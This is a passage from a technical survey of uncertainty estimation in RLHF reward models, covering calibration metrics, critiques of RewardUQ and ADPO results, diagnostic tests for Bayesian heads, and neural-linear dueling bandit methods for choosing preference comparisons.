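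A higher ranking score therefore doesn't prove that the uncertainty is better. One way to isolate the intervals' contribution is to subtract the score the same rewards would get without them. For model A, the wide intervals add 0.15 and the narrower ones 0.21.

### Calibration of predictions and bounds

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions of similar probability into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and actual win frequencies across bins. If the predictions in a bin average 80% and the favoured response wins 72% of the time, that bin's gap is 0.08.

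The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) is the equivalent for intervals. It groups pairs by the upper bound on their win probability and counts a gap only when a group's actual win frequency is above its average upper bound. If the average upper bound is 85%, a win frequency of 72% adds nothing to the error. The study includes every pair in both orders, so the lower bounds give the same error.

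EBCE is a lenient measure. Bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would give a perfect score of zero. Bounds of zero width give an EBCE of half the ECE, because reversing a pair turns an overestimate into an equal underestimate, and EBCE counts only one of them. When choosing settings, the researchers required an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01. An ordinary reward model with an ECE just under 0.02 would meet both limits without any intervals.

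### What RewardUQ found

The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the small-network ensemble when trained on UltraFeedback, so *RewardUQ* makes no definite recommendation.

There are at least two possible reasons for the UltraFeedback result. The ensemble's small networks are nonlinear, so they can express preferences that no linear head can. The researchers also tried 27 combinations of settings for the ensemble and nine for the Bayesian head, which gave the ensemble more chances to fit the tuning dataset.

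The backbone's earlier training had a large effect. Both methods that use frozen embeddings did much better on Skywork backbones than on general-purpose Qwen3, where the LoRA ensemble and dropout beat them. This makes sense because the LoRA ensemble and dropout adjust the features during training, so they depend less on the backbone's original features.

Larger backbones brought diminishing returns. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes decreased. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in larger models. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities close to 50%, and were slightly overconfident when they favoured one response.

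*RewardUQ* reports that ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. When ECE is below 0.10, even zero-width intervals would keep EBCE below 0.05, so these figures are little evidence that the intervals have the right width. The clearest failure was the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, where EBCE rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting.

### Limits of the comparison

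The methods' intervals are on different scales. The Bayesian head's intervals extend 0.5 standard deviations on each side, while those for the small-network ensemble and dropout extend 2. For a Gaussian, these intervals contain 38% and 95% of the probability, respectively.

Suppose two rewards differ by 1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.4. With a multiplier of 0.5, each interval extends 0.2 from its centre, so the intervals don't overlap and the prediction counts as confident. With a multiplier of 2, each extends 0.8, so they overlap and the prediction counts as unsure. Only the multiplier changed, so the ranking of methods partly reflects that choice. A fairer comparison would set each method's multiplier so that all methods give confident predictions for the same share of pairs, and then count the mistakes.

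The Bayesian head's standard deviation has two problems. *RewardUQ* leaves the weights w out of H, and its printed equations scale λ differently in the fit and in H, as described earlier. If the released code follows those equations, reusing λ = 0.01 on the larger Tulu data would reduce the prior standard deviation in the fit from 0.04 to 0.02 but leave the one in H at 10. The small multiplier may partly compensate for this.

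The intervals also ignore the error that two responses share, and the released *RewardUQ* package doesn't return the covariance needed to correct for it.

The Bayesian head may also not have finished training. It made one pass through the data in batches of 64 comparisons, or about 970 steps for UltraFeedback. On all four Skywork backbones, its best learning rate was 0.1, the highest the researchers tried. A higher learning rate or more steps might have improved the fit.

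Most of these problems affect the Bayesian head on every backbone, so they weaken the finding about backbones less than they weaken the ranking of methods. The advantage of reward-tuned backbones is also large and consistent, but it is much less certain that the Bayesian head beats the alternatives.

The researchers trained no policy, because they wanted to judge the uncertainty separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used the same code to help train policies, but with the small-network ensemble instead of the Bayesian head. Methods that do well on standard tests may not lead to good decisions. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, 2026) compared methods on datasets with many human labels per item. Methods that ranked at the top for the quality of the resulting decisions sometimes ranked at the bottom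 on common substitute tests, or the reverse.

### General-purpose or reward-tuned

A reward-tuned backbone is the sensible default for a Bayesian head that judges ordinary chat responses. It is a weaker choice when the new labellers value something the earlier ones ignored. For example, nurses comparing medical answers may prefer those that explain when to see a doctor. If earlier labellers treated such advice as padding, the reward-tuned backbone may barely represent it. A general-purpose model, which was not trained on those earlier preferences, may still represent the advice well, though not necessarily in a form that a linear head can use.

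Trying both doesn't take long. On the hardware assumed earlier, embedding the 200,000 responses would take about 10 minutes with a 0.6-billion-weight backbone and about nine hours with a 32-billion-weight one. Each head then takes seconds to fit, although λ needs choosing again for every backbone because the embeddings have different scales.

Repeating the fit with increasing numbers of comparisons helps explain why a reward-tuned backbone outperforms a general-purpose one. If the general-purpose backbone catches up at 50,000 comparisons, the tuned backbone's advantage was mainly that it needed fewer labels. If the gap remains, the general-purpose features probably lack something that a linear head needs.

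The held-out comparisons should come from the labellers whose preferences matter, not from a public benchmark. Reward-model developers can see RewardBench and may make choices that improve their scores on it. Skywork's developers published the 77,000-comparison training set, so their backbones may already have learned from some of those pairs.

The next five tests are ordered roughly by how much work they take. They require comparisons that were not used to fit the head or choose λ, and the data should be split by prompt.

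### Calibration on held-out comparisons

A calibration test should include each pair in both orders, group the pairs by averaged win probability, and compare the predictions with the actual frequencies. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 by chance, so a difference of 0.01 between two methods would mean very little. With 10,000 pairs, the chance error falls to about 0.007.

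The labels should be individual votes. If 60% of people prefer response A and the dataset records only the majority's choice, A appears to win every time, and a model that correctly predicts 60% looks underconfident. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that ordinary training can similarly give the same label to 51% and 99% preferences. It suggests training on stated probabilities with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. Individual human votes avoid much of this problem, because their frequencies are right even though each vote is noisy.

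If predictions on familiar prompts are too extreme, the likely causes are a λ that is too small or a backbone trained on the same comparisons as the head. If refitting the head on comparisons the backbone was not trained on restores calibration, the cause was probably the reuse of labels.

A model can also look well calibrated overall because its errors cancel. In the earlier example about moderately direct answers, the model was right on average but wrong about every pair. Checking calibration separately by topic and by the gap in length or directness can reveal such errors. If the errors have opposite signs in different groups, the reward probably isn't linear in the features.

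### Error rates by predicted variance

The simplest version of this test sorts predictions by variance and checks whether errors become more common as variance rises. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a similar test, measuring prediction error on the half of the samples with the lowest uncertainty under each method. Selecting samples with dropout or ensembles generally gave lower error than selecting them at random, but the results were inconsistent across the paper's three datasets.

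Sorting pairwise comparisons by variance can be a misleading test of the uncertainty. A pair with a very short Δ has both a small margin and a small variance, so the predicted preference probability is close to 50%. Errors may therefore be most common where the variance is lowest, even if the posterior is exactly right.

It's better to compare pairs with the same fitted margin. A margin of 1.39 corresponds to a win probability of 80%. If the margin's standard deviation is 0.3, the win probability averaged over that uncertainty is still 80%, but if the standard deviation is 2, it falls to 70%. With 1,000 pairs at each standard deviation, the standard error of the difference in win rates is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points should be obvious. If the favoured response wins 80% of the time in both groups, the standard deviation of 2 is too large. If it wins only 70% of the time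 in both, the standard deviation of 0.3 is too small.

The pairs in each group should cover many kinds of difference. A thousand pairs that differ only in humour all test the same weight, so their errors will go in the same direction.

A failure here despite good overall calibration suggests an error in the covariance, such as missing weights w, mismatched values of λ or an outdated H. You can check this by refitting the head on 20 random resamples of the stored Δ vectors and comparing the spread of the margins with the formula. The two should roughly agree in directions with plenty of data. If they do, the problem is more likely to be in the features.

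### A withheld topic or response style

One way to test the uncertainty is to hold out every comparison about one topic, such as medicine, or every pair containing one style of response, such as bullet points, and fit the head to the rest. Accuracy may fall on the held-out comparisons, but the variance should then rise enough to keep the averaged probabilities well calibrated.

Any system that treats uncertain responses differently relies on the variance rising on unfamiliar topics. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* proposes sending uncertain cases to a slower language-model judge, because reward models trained on human preferences generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs. If the variance stays low on a new topic, few cases on that topic will reach the judge.

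Suppose accuracy falls from 72% on familiar topics to 60% on medical questions, but the typical standard deviation of a margin remains 0.5. The backbone probably embeds medical responses too similarly to familiar ones.

Withholding a topic can reveal different faults from withholding a style, because much of what is specific to the topic cancels in Δ. People may like blunt answers about programming and dislike them about illness, but if a programming pair and a medical pair have the same Δ, the head gives them the same margin and variance. A model that fails on new topics but handles new styles may therefore lack features that combine the prompt with the quality of the response.

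The test covers only the head unless the backbone's training also excluded the withheld comparisons. Medical comparisons would be hard to remove from the 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. With that backbone, a low variance on medical questions may be justified if the predictions on them are accurate.

### Similar embeddings with a clear preference

Researchers can make test pairs by taking good answers and changing one important detail in each, such as a digit in a calculation or the word "not" in a safety warning. Ten people then judge each pair, and the researchers keep the pairs on which at least nine agree. Existing data may supply more examples. To find them, researchers can standardise the features and look for near-unanimous votes among the pairs with the shortest Δ.

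The model fails if it predicts close to 50% with a small standard deviation. Feature collapse causes this failure, and correcting H won't fix it.

A second fit can show whether the distinction is missing from the embedding or only compressed. The developer fits a separate logistic regression to several thousand of these pairs, rescaling Δ so that the small differences count, and tests it on held-out pairs. If the regression usually predicts the winner, the embedding contains the distinction on a scale too small for the shared λ, and a weaker prior on those directions may be enough. If it does no better than chance, a linear head probably can't recover the distinction from that embedding. The developer then needs another backbone or an extra feature, such as the output of a program that checks the arithmetic.

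### Comparison with retrained backbones

The test that needs the most compute uses the earlier method of fine-tuning several copies of the backbone and comparing their margins. The copies should have different random seeds but the same comparisons, because if the comparisons were resampled, the disagreement between copies would reflect uncertainty about the head as well as the features.

Suppose the head's variance averages 0.10 both on familiar topics and on a withheld one, and the variance of the margins between copies is 0.05 on familiar topics and 0.60 on the withheld topic. The total standard deviation is then 0.39 on familiar topics and 0.84 on the withheld one, but a single head gives 0.32 on both. Its error bars are a little too narrow on familiar topics and more than two and a half times too narrow on the withheld one. This kind of failure means the comparisons don't fully determine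 the features.

Three copies give only a rough estimate of the variance for any one pair, so the test should average over thousands of pairs. Fine-tuning three copies of an eight-billion-parameter backbone on 100,000 comparisons would take about 20 hours on the hardware assumed earlier.

Close agreement between the copies is weaker evidence than strong disagreement, because they all start from the same pretrained model and may have the same faults, so a backbone from another model family is worth adding. A developer who keeps the backbone frozen can only compare different pretrained models, ideally ones with similar held-out loss, so that disagreement doesn't just reflect one poor backbone. If equally accurate backbones disagree on some pairs, new labels for those pairs may show which features to trust.

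## Choosing comparisons with a neural-linear bandit

Once the posterior variance has passed tests like these, a developer can use it to decide which comparisons are worth collecting. This is a dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, here responses to a prompt, learns only which one a person prefers, and uses the answer to pick better next time. A neural-linear bandit takes its features from a neural network and its uncertainty from a Bayesian linear model on those features, so a reward model with a Bayesian head already has the necessary parts.

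Errors in the variance do more harm when the learner uses it to choose comparisons. If the variance is too small for some kind of response, the learner stops requesting comparisons of those responses and never collects the labels that would reveal the error.

### One round of the loop

1. Pick a prompt and have the current language model write several candidate responses.
2. Run the backbone on each candidate and store its embedding z.
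3. Draw a head θ̃ from the posterior, a Gaussian with mean θ and covariance H⁻¹.
4. Take the candidate with the highest θ̃ᵀz.
5. Choose a rival for it.
6. Ask a person which of the two is better, and store both texts, Δ and the answer.
7. Refit θ and update H.
8. After a set number of answers, retrain the backbone, embed every stored response again, and rebuild θ and H.

Step 3 uses the Cholesky factor L from the Laplace fit, where H = LLᵀ. It draws a vector ε of independent standard normal numbers, solves Lᵀu = ε, and sets θ̃ = θ + u. Steps 3 and 4 are Thompson sampling, as in the wheel bandit. Each candidate ranks first with the posterior probability that it is the best, so the loop keeps trying responses that might be best and gradually drops the rest.

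Like computing one posterior variance, drawing a head takes a negligible amount of computation next to running the backbone.

### Rules for choosing the pair

Step 5 does not specify how to choose the rival, and some rules for choosing it also replace step 4. The simplest rule is a second Thompson draw, in which the learner independently draws another head and takes the best candidate under it, drawing again if that candidate is the same as the first response.

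An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule uses an optimistic bonus for uncertainty instead of random draws. In *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Oh, Park and Paik (2025) describe one version, which they trace to earlier work on linear rewards. The first response is the one with the highest fitted reward. The second is the candidate that maximises θᵀz + a√(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ), where Δ is its difference from the first response and a sets the size of the bonus. A candidate can therefore be chosen because its fitted reward is high or because its comparison with the first response is uncertain.

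The largest-variance rule ignores the rewards and picks the pair with the highest ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ. The information-gain rule also considers how noisy the answer will be. A new comparison changes H to H + wΔΔᵀ, which raises the logarithm of H's determinant by

log(1 + w ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ).

Half of this is the reduction in the Gaussian posterior's entropy. In the two-feature example, H = diag(4.37, 1) after the 16 comparisons. Another pair that differs only in directness, with Δ = (1, 0), has a variance of 0.23 and w = 0.21, so the formula gives about 0.05. A pair that differs only in humour, with Δ = (0, 1), has a variance of 1 and w = 0.25, so the formula gives 0.22. The rule therefore selects the pair that differs in humour, which no labeller has yet judged.

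The rules give different comparisons when some responses are much better than others. Suppose there are three candidates. B is plain, A is three units more direct than B, and C is as direct as B but one unit funnier.

| Pair | Mean margin | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.51 | 2.06 | 0.13 |
| A and C | 2.51 | 3.06 | 0.19 |
| B and C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The largest-variance rule picks A and C. So does the UCB rule with a = 2, because C's optimistic score is 3.50 and B's is 2.87. With a = 1, no other response has an optimistic score above A's own 2.51, so the rule as written compares A with itself. This is acceptable in bandit theory, where showing the best response twice adds no regret, but it wastes a label, so a program should exclude self-comparisons.

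In this example, a Thompson draw favours A 91% of the time, C 7% and B 2%. Two draws choose the same response about 84% of the time, and when they differ, they choose A and C about three-quarters of the time. Only the information-gain rule picks B and C. Labellers will probably prefer A to either of them, so comparisons with A would provide little information.

The formula can underestimate the value of a comparison whose answer seems predictable, because it computes w only at the fitted margin. For a pair ten units apart in directness, the fitted margin is 8.4 and the formula gives just 0.005. But the posterior leaves a 4% chance that directness is a disadvantage, and a preference for the less direct response would be very informative. Numerical integration over the posterior gives an expected gain of 0.13 nats for this pair and 0.09 for the humour pair, which reverses the formula's ranking.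 Averaging over the posterior is safer when the variances are large.

### Learning the reward or finding good responses

Choosing B and C means paying a labeller to compare the two responses with the lowest expected rewards. Whether this makes sense depends on what the labels are for.

If the users of a live product supply the comparisons, every poor response they see makes the product worse for them. Regret measures how far the responses shown fall short of the best available one, and it has several definitions. Oh and colleagues distinguish average regret, the best available reward minus the mean reward of the two responses shown, from weak regret, which counts only the better of the two. If the fitted rewards are right, showing A and C gives an average regret of 1.25 and a weak regret of zero, while showing B and C gives 2.51 on both measures.

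Paid labellers can read poor responses without much harm, so only the final reward model matters. If the policy can write responses like A, that model must rank the best responses correctly, but mistakes in ranking B against C matter much less.

Comparing B and C can still be useful because all responses share the same head, so labels about humour in two vague responses also change the predictions for direct ones. This works if a joke adds as much to a direct answer as to a vague one. If labellers like jokes in vague answers but find them distracting in direct ones, and the backbone has no feature for the combination, these labels make the model more confident about a wrong prediction. Comparing strong candidates depends less on the features being right, and is probably the better default for a reward model that will train a policy.

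Another rule described by Oh and colleagues combines both aims. It eliminates every response that is clearly worse than another, then picks the most uncertain pair among the survivors. With an uncertainty multiplier of 1.6, the rule eliminates B in the example because the gap between A and B is 2.51, which exceeds their scaled uncertainty of 1.6 × 1.44 = 2.30. C survives, so the learner compares A and C.

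Thompson sampling has the opposite weakness to information gain. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) point out in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* that it never chooses an option with no chance of being best, even if trying that option would reveal a lot about the others. It also ignores how many labels remain, although exploring is a poor use of the last few if the aim is to show good responses.

### Choosing a batch

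Labelling teams normally work on batches of comparisons. If they rank the pool by variance and send off the top 100 pairs, those pairs may all test the same preference. For example, if the pool contains 100 humour pairs with Δ = (0, 1), they all rank above the directness pairs. With w = 0.25, however, 14 humour comparisons raise the second entry of H to 4.5, after which directness is more uncertain than humour. Most of the batch would therefore test a preference that the first few answers had already largely settled.

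The remedy is to update H after each selection, before any answers arrive. This is possible because w and Δ are both available in advance, although w will change slightly after the refit. If the learner has just selected a pair with difference Δ* and variance v*, every other pair's variance falls by

w c² / (1 + w v*), where c = ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ*.

Once the program has solved for H⁻¹Δ*, computing c for 100,000 candidate pairs takes fewer than a billion operations per selection. Pairs similar to the chosen one move down the ranking, while unrelated pairs keep their places.

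Repeatedly choosing the comparison with the largest information gain is a greedy form of D-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that chooses a set of measurements to maximise the determinant of H. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that recent papers have adapted D-optimal design to preference collection in several ways.

### What the 2018 comparison found

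Riquelme and colleagues named the neural-linear method and tested it against many other ways of getting a posterior from a neural network. They turned standard datasets into bandit problems with numerical rewards, in which the learner sees an input, chooses an action and receives the reward for that action only. Every method used Thompson sampling or a simple alternative to it. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units.

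The method updates the Bayesian regression after each observation but trains the network only every 20 steps. After each round of network training, it passes over all the past data to compute new features for the regression. It does not use the network's own output weights to make decisions.

The table gives regret for versions with default settings, as a percentage of the regret from random choices. The mean rank covers all the problems and about 50 method variants, and lower is better.

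| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear posterior on raw inputs | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| Neural-linear | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Network without exploration | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Variational inference on the whole network | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |

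A neural-linear version with settings tuned on Statlog had a mean rank of 17.4, ahead of the best versions of dropout, bootstrapped networks and variational inference. A linear model with an exact posterior on the raw inputs ranked even higher. It did much worse than the neural-linear version on Statlog, which a linear model can't fit, but much better on the Financial and Jester data. Learned features are worth the extra work only when the existing ones are inadequate. This is an argument for starting a reward model with a frozen backbone and retraining it only after tests show that a linear head on its features can't fit the preferences.

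Riquelme and colleagues attribute the poor results of variational inference to learning the representation and the uncertainty together, when the learner has to act before either has converged. Their criticism concerns methods that place a distribution over the whole network's weights. A variational last layer has a milder form of this problem, and it did well on the wheel bandit.

A further simulation shows that a more accurate posterior doesn't always give lower regret. With 20 linear actions, keeping only the diagonal of the precision matrix (the equivalent of H here) gave lower regret than the exact posterior. This approximation underestimates the variance when features are correlated, so it explores less, and these problems evidently needed less exploration. Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix instead explored far too much in high dimensions. Low regret in a bandit test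 is therefore weak evidence that the error bars are right.

They also describe how a poor posterior approximation can go unnoticed. A learner using one may settle on a single inferior action and collect plenty of data about it. The approximate and exact posteriors then come to agree on those data, and both stay close to the prior everywhere else, so comparing them would suggest that the approximation is good even though the regret was already terrible. For the same reason, a developer should test calibration on randomly chosen comparisons as well as on those the learner selected.

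### What retraining does to H

H measures how much evidence there is in each direction of the embedding. Retraining changes what those directions mean, so the old H doesn't apply to the new features.

Suppose retraining only swaps the order of the example's two features, so that humour comes first. The old H = diag(4.37, 1) would now give a standard deviation of 0.48 for the value of humour and imply that there was no data on directness. The learner would therefore select more comparisons that test directness, which labellers have already judged 16 times, and neglect humour. Real retraining blends and stretches features in less obvious ways, but it causes the same kind of error.

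Rebuilding H from the stored comparisons avoids this. The main burden is computation, since the texts of 100,000 comparisons take up well under a gigabyte. On the hardware assumed earlier, fine-tuning the eight-billion-weight backbone on that many comparisons takes nearly seven hours, and embedding the responses again takes a little over two. A developer who retrained after every 10,000 labels would need about 49 hours of computing to reach 100,000. Retraining after every 20 labels, as in the 2018 experiments, is not feasible. The developer also has to choose λ again at each retraining.

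Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, observed that a neural-linear learner without enough memory to keep all its data loses what it had learned about exploration whenever its features change, a form of catastrophic forgetting. They proposed likelihood matching as a remedy and tested it in simulations on regression, classification and sentiment analysis. Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, developed a version that runs entirely online. It performed about as well as a learner with unlimited memory on a variety of datasets.

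A small memory can't fully determine a new H for a language model. With 4,096 features, H has 8.4 million distinct entries, and 1,000 remembered comparisons give at most 1,000 variances to match. The rest has to come from the prior or another assumption. Carrying evidence over would help a reward model mainly by avoiding the two hours of embedding, which an overnight job can do without approximation.

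Using the same labels to train the backbone and fit the head causes overconfidence, which in a bandit also affects which comparisons are labelled next. If the backbone has partly memorised the early humour comparisons, H will show too little uncertainty about humour, and the bandit will stop choosing humour comparisons too soon. The developer can prevent this by reserving some labels for the head alone.

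### Regret when the features are known

Bandit theory bounds the regret of this loop under strong assumptions. The basic setting assumes that the reward is exactly θᵀz, the embedding z is known and fixed, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Total regret over T comparisons is then at most of order d√T, where d is the number of features. Oh and colleagues cite proofs of this upper bound for both UCB and Thompson sampling, and a lower bound of √(dT) for any method.

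The argument for UCB starts by bounding the error in any predicted margin, which with high probability is at most about √d times that margin's standard deviation. Each comparison shrinks the variance in its own direction, so the variances of the chosen pairs add up to at most about d log T over T comparisons. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, their standard deviations then add up to at most about √(dT), ignoring logarithms. Multiplying by the √d from the error bound gives d√T.

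Average regret per comparison therefore falls toward zero as d/√T. But if every hidden constant is 1, the bound on average regret falls below 1 only after d² comparisons, which is 16.8 million for 4,096 features.

The constant κ from earlier, the largest value of 1/w, equals e^M + 2 + e^(−M), where M is the largest possible margin. It is about 57 when M is 4 and about 2,980 when M is 8.

### Active preference optimisation

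Das and colleagues' active preference optimisation (APO) applies this theory to collecting preferences for language models. In each round, APO fits θ to the comparisons so far, finds the pair of responses with the largest variance for each prompt, and collects a preference on the pair with the largest variance across all prompts. After the last comparison, it averages all the fitted heads and chooses the best response to each prompt under that average.

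The guarantee covers the final policy, not the responses shown along the way. The reward lost on the worst prompt is at most of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of θ. The proof relies on APO always picking the most uncertain pair, so no other pair has a larger variance. The variances of the chosen pairs must shrink on average, so the variance on every prompt must shrink too. The APO paper conjectures that the √κ is unavoidable for a guarantee about rewards, although methods that measure regret in win probabilities have largely removed it.

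With 4,096 features and margins up to 4, the bound drops below 1 after about 950 million comparisons, again with every other constant set to 1. Projecting the embeddings onto 100 directions would cut this to about 570,000, but would make the reward less likely to be linear in the remaining features. The guarantee shows how the error shrinks, but a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy.

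They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail, using the earlier example in which the learner never samples the one prompt whose Δ is different. With 10,000 prompts and 100 comparisons, this happens with a probability of at least 98%, and the learned policy loses a reward of 9.2 on the missed prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is about 0.0009. The result shows that random sampling can miss rare and important cases, such as an unusual safety question, but not that it is bad on average.

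Both experiments used the practical version, which drops the weights w and selects pairs in batches. The first used GPT-2 on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the preferences. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. This eightfold reduction in pairs is surprisingly large for such an easy task, and may be partly due to insufficient training of the random baseline. A policy trained with 10% of the pairs beat one trained with the random 40% by 60 to 40.

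The second experiment used Gemma-2B and dialogue data from Anthropic. Das and colleagues built the training set to contain many near-ties. Of its 8,000 pairs, 4,500 had a reward gap between −1 and 1 according to a separate reward model, and only 1,000 had a gap above 3. They expected random selection to do badly on such a mixture. APO's policy again won by 60 to 40, according to the same reward model. No person compared the policies' responses in either experiment.

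Das and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. If that model stays frozen, the features are known and fixed, as the theorem requires, but the reward may not be linear in them. If the model is trained during the loop, the theorem no longer applies. Their more general version of the theorem does not assume linearity and replaces d with a measure of how complicated the possible preference functions are, which is likely to be enormous for a whole language model.

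### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

While APO chooses which pair to ask about, the learner in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) receives prompts one at a time and decides whether to ask at all. The paper's algorithm, APPO, draws one response at random and picks a second with the highest optimistic margin over it. If the standard deviation of that margin is below a threshold, the learner shows the pair without asking for a preference. Otherwise it replaces the response it picked with one drawn from its current policy, asks for a preference and updates.

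The theory also assumes a minimum gap g between the best response to any prompt and every worse response. Total regret is then of order d²/g and the number of queries is of order d²/g². Neither grows with the number of prompts, because the learner stops querying once its estimates are accurate enough. The algorithm must either be given g in advance or search for it.

This assumption fits language models badly. Changing one word of a good answer may make it only slightly worse, so g is close to zero. Even with g = 0.1 and d = 4,096 features, d²/g² is about 1.7 billion.

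For real language models, Ji and colleagues replaced the variance with a simpler criterion, the size of the predicted margin. Their method, ADPO, trains the policy directly on preferences. A person labels the comparison when the margin is small, and when it is large, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but only this version fits the text and the reported query counts.) A small margin may reflect a true near-tie, so this isn't a test of epistemic uncertainty. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover ADPO.

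They fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on a dataset of 62,000 comparisons and averaged its scores on six public benchmarks.

| Training | Human labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Standard, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without predicted labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

The paper presents this as better performance with half the labels, but stopping ordinary training early saved nearly as many labels and lost only 0.06 points. Without the predicted labels, ADPO did slightly worse than early stopping, so choosing pairs by their margin seems to have contributed nothing. The gain also depends on TruthfulQA, where ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than standard training. It averaged 0.3 points lower on the other five benchmarks. All six test knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness, and none directly measures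 whether people prefer the responses.

### Guarantees for learned features

Both of these theories assume that the features are given. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) proved the first regret bound for a learner that trains its network as it goes and explores only in the last layer, in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*. Their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, learns from numerical rewards. It retrains the network periodically but never rebuilds its version of H, so each past observation stays in the matrix with the features it had when it arrived. This practice caused the failure in the swapped-feature example.

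The proof avoids this problem by assuming an extremely wide network. Training can fit the data in such a network by changing each weight only slightly, so the features hardly change and the old matrix remains nearly right. The regret bound has one term that grows as √T, as in the linear case, and another of order T/m^(1/6), where m is the width. The second term also grows as √T if m is at least T³ and the network's approximation error stays bounded. For the 15,000 rounds in the experiments, T³ is 3.4 × 10¹², whereas the networks were 2,000 units wide.

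Those experiments used three classification datasets turned into bandit problems. Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than a linear learner, the neural-linear method of Riquelme and colleagues, and a method that explores with every layer. The networks were far too narrow for the theorem to apply, so it doesn't explain these results.

Oh and colleagues extend the approach to dueling bandits. With comparisons, θ has no closed-form solution, so the size of the fitted head is harder to bound, and the required network width rises to T⁶. Their basic algorithm has regret of order d√T. A variance-aware version replaces √T with the square root of the summed label variances and adds a smaller term, √(dT). The improvement is large when labels are nearly noiseless, but if the variance of a typical human label is 0.2, the main term falls by only about half.

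The variance-aware version shouldn't be used to compute error bars for a reward model. It divides each ΔΔᵀ by the label variance, while the Laplace approximation multiplies by it. Dividing would be right if each label measured the margin directly, with more noise on hard comparisons. But under the Bradley-Terry model, near-ties are the most informative comparisons despite their noise, because a small change in the margin changes the win probability most there. With the 16 directness comparisons, dividing gives a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.48. The proof still holds because it restricts the rewards to a narrow range and allows a large multiplier.

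In tests on simulated rewards with five inputs and five options, all versions of the algorithm had lower regret than the linear and all-layer methods they were compared with. The variance-aware version had its clearest advantage on a dataset with noiseless preferences, which human labellers never provide. Its average regret there after 200 rounds was 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the basic version.

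### Exploring with every layer

Verma and colleagues proposed neural dueling bandits in 2024. Their method uses gradients with respect to all the network's weights, instead of the embedding that a last-layer method uses. According to Oh and colleagues, the regret is again of order d√T, but d here measures the complexity of the whole network, and the proof requires a network width of T¹⁴.

Exploring with every layer has an advantage when the embedding loses distinctions between responses. Two responses with the same embedding may still have different gradients, so an all-layer method may select a pair that the variance and information-gain rules would never choose.

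The obstacle is the size of the matrix, which also ruled out a full posterior at the start. Xu and colleagues had to use a diagonal approximation even for a small network. The all-layer method still took 19,028 seconds on Statlog, compared with 783 for Neural-LinUCB, and had higher regret on all three datasets. They suggest that the approximation may partly explain the higher regret, so the result is little evidence of how the full matrix would perform.

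| Method | What it assumes about the features | Frozen language model | Language model fine-tuned during the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO (Das and colleagues) | Known and fixed, with a linear reward | Fixed, but linearity is uncertain | No |
| APPO (Ji and colleagues) | The same, plus a minimum reward gap | Fixed, but the gap is close to zero | No |
| Neural-LinUCB (Xu and colleagues) | Learned by a network of width T³ that hardly moves | Doesn't apply | No |
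| Dueling version (Oh and colleagues) | The same, with width T⁶ | Doesn't apply | No |
| Neural dueling bandits (Verma and colleagues) | All layers explored, with width T¹⁴ | Doesn't apply | No |

Light fine-tuning, for example with LoRA, may change a language model's features only a little, which would make an old H less misleading. But the proofs rely on the network's width for this stability, and 4,096 units are far too few.

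A cheaper way to protect against lost distinctions is to choose some pairs at random. If 1% of the pairs in a pool have nearly identical embeddings but a clear winner, a developer who spends 500 of 5,000 labels on random pairs will find about five of them. Those labels barely change the head, because the embedding difference Δ is close to zero, but they change the backbone when the developer next retrains it, because moving the winner's embedding away from the loser's lowers the loss. If the developer tests the model on the random labels before training on them, they also provide an unbiased check on calibration.

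## Experiments on collecting feedback for language models

Several groups have tried to measure how many labels a posterior saves when a real language model writes the responses, since theory doesn't predict this number. Most compare a selection rule with random pairs. This is a weak test of the uncertainty estimates, because rules that use a posterior also tend to pick better or more varied responses than random selection does, so they could beat it even if their variances were badly wrong.

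### A Laplace head on Pythia-70M

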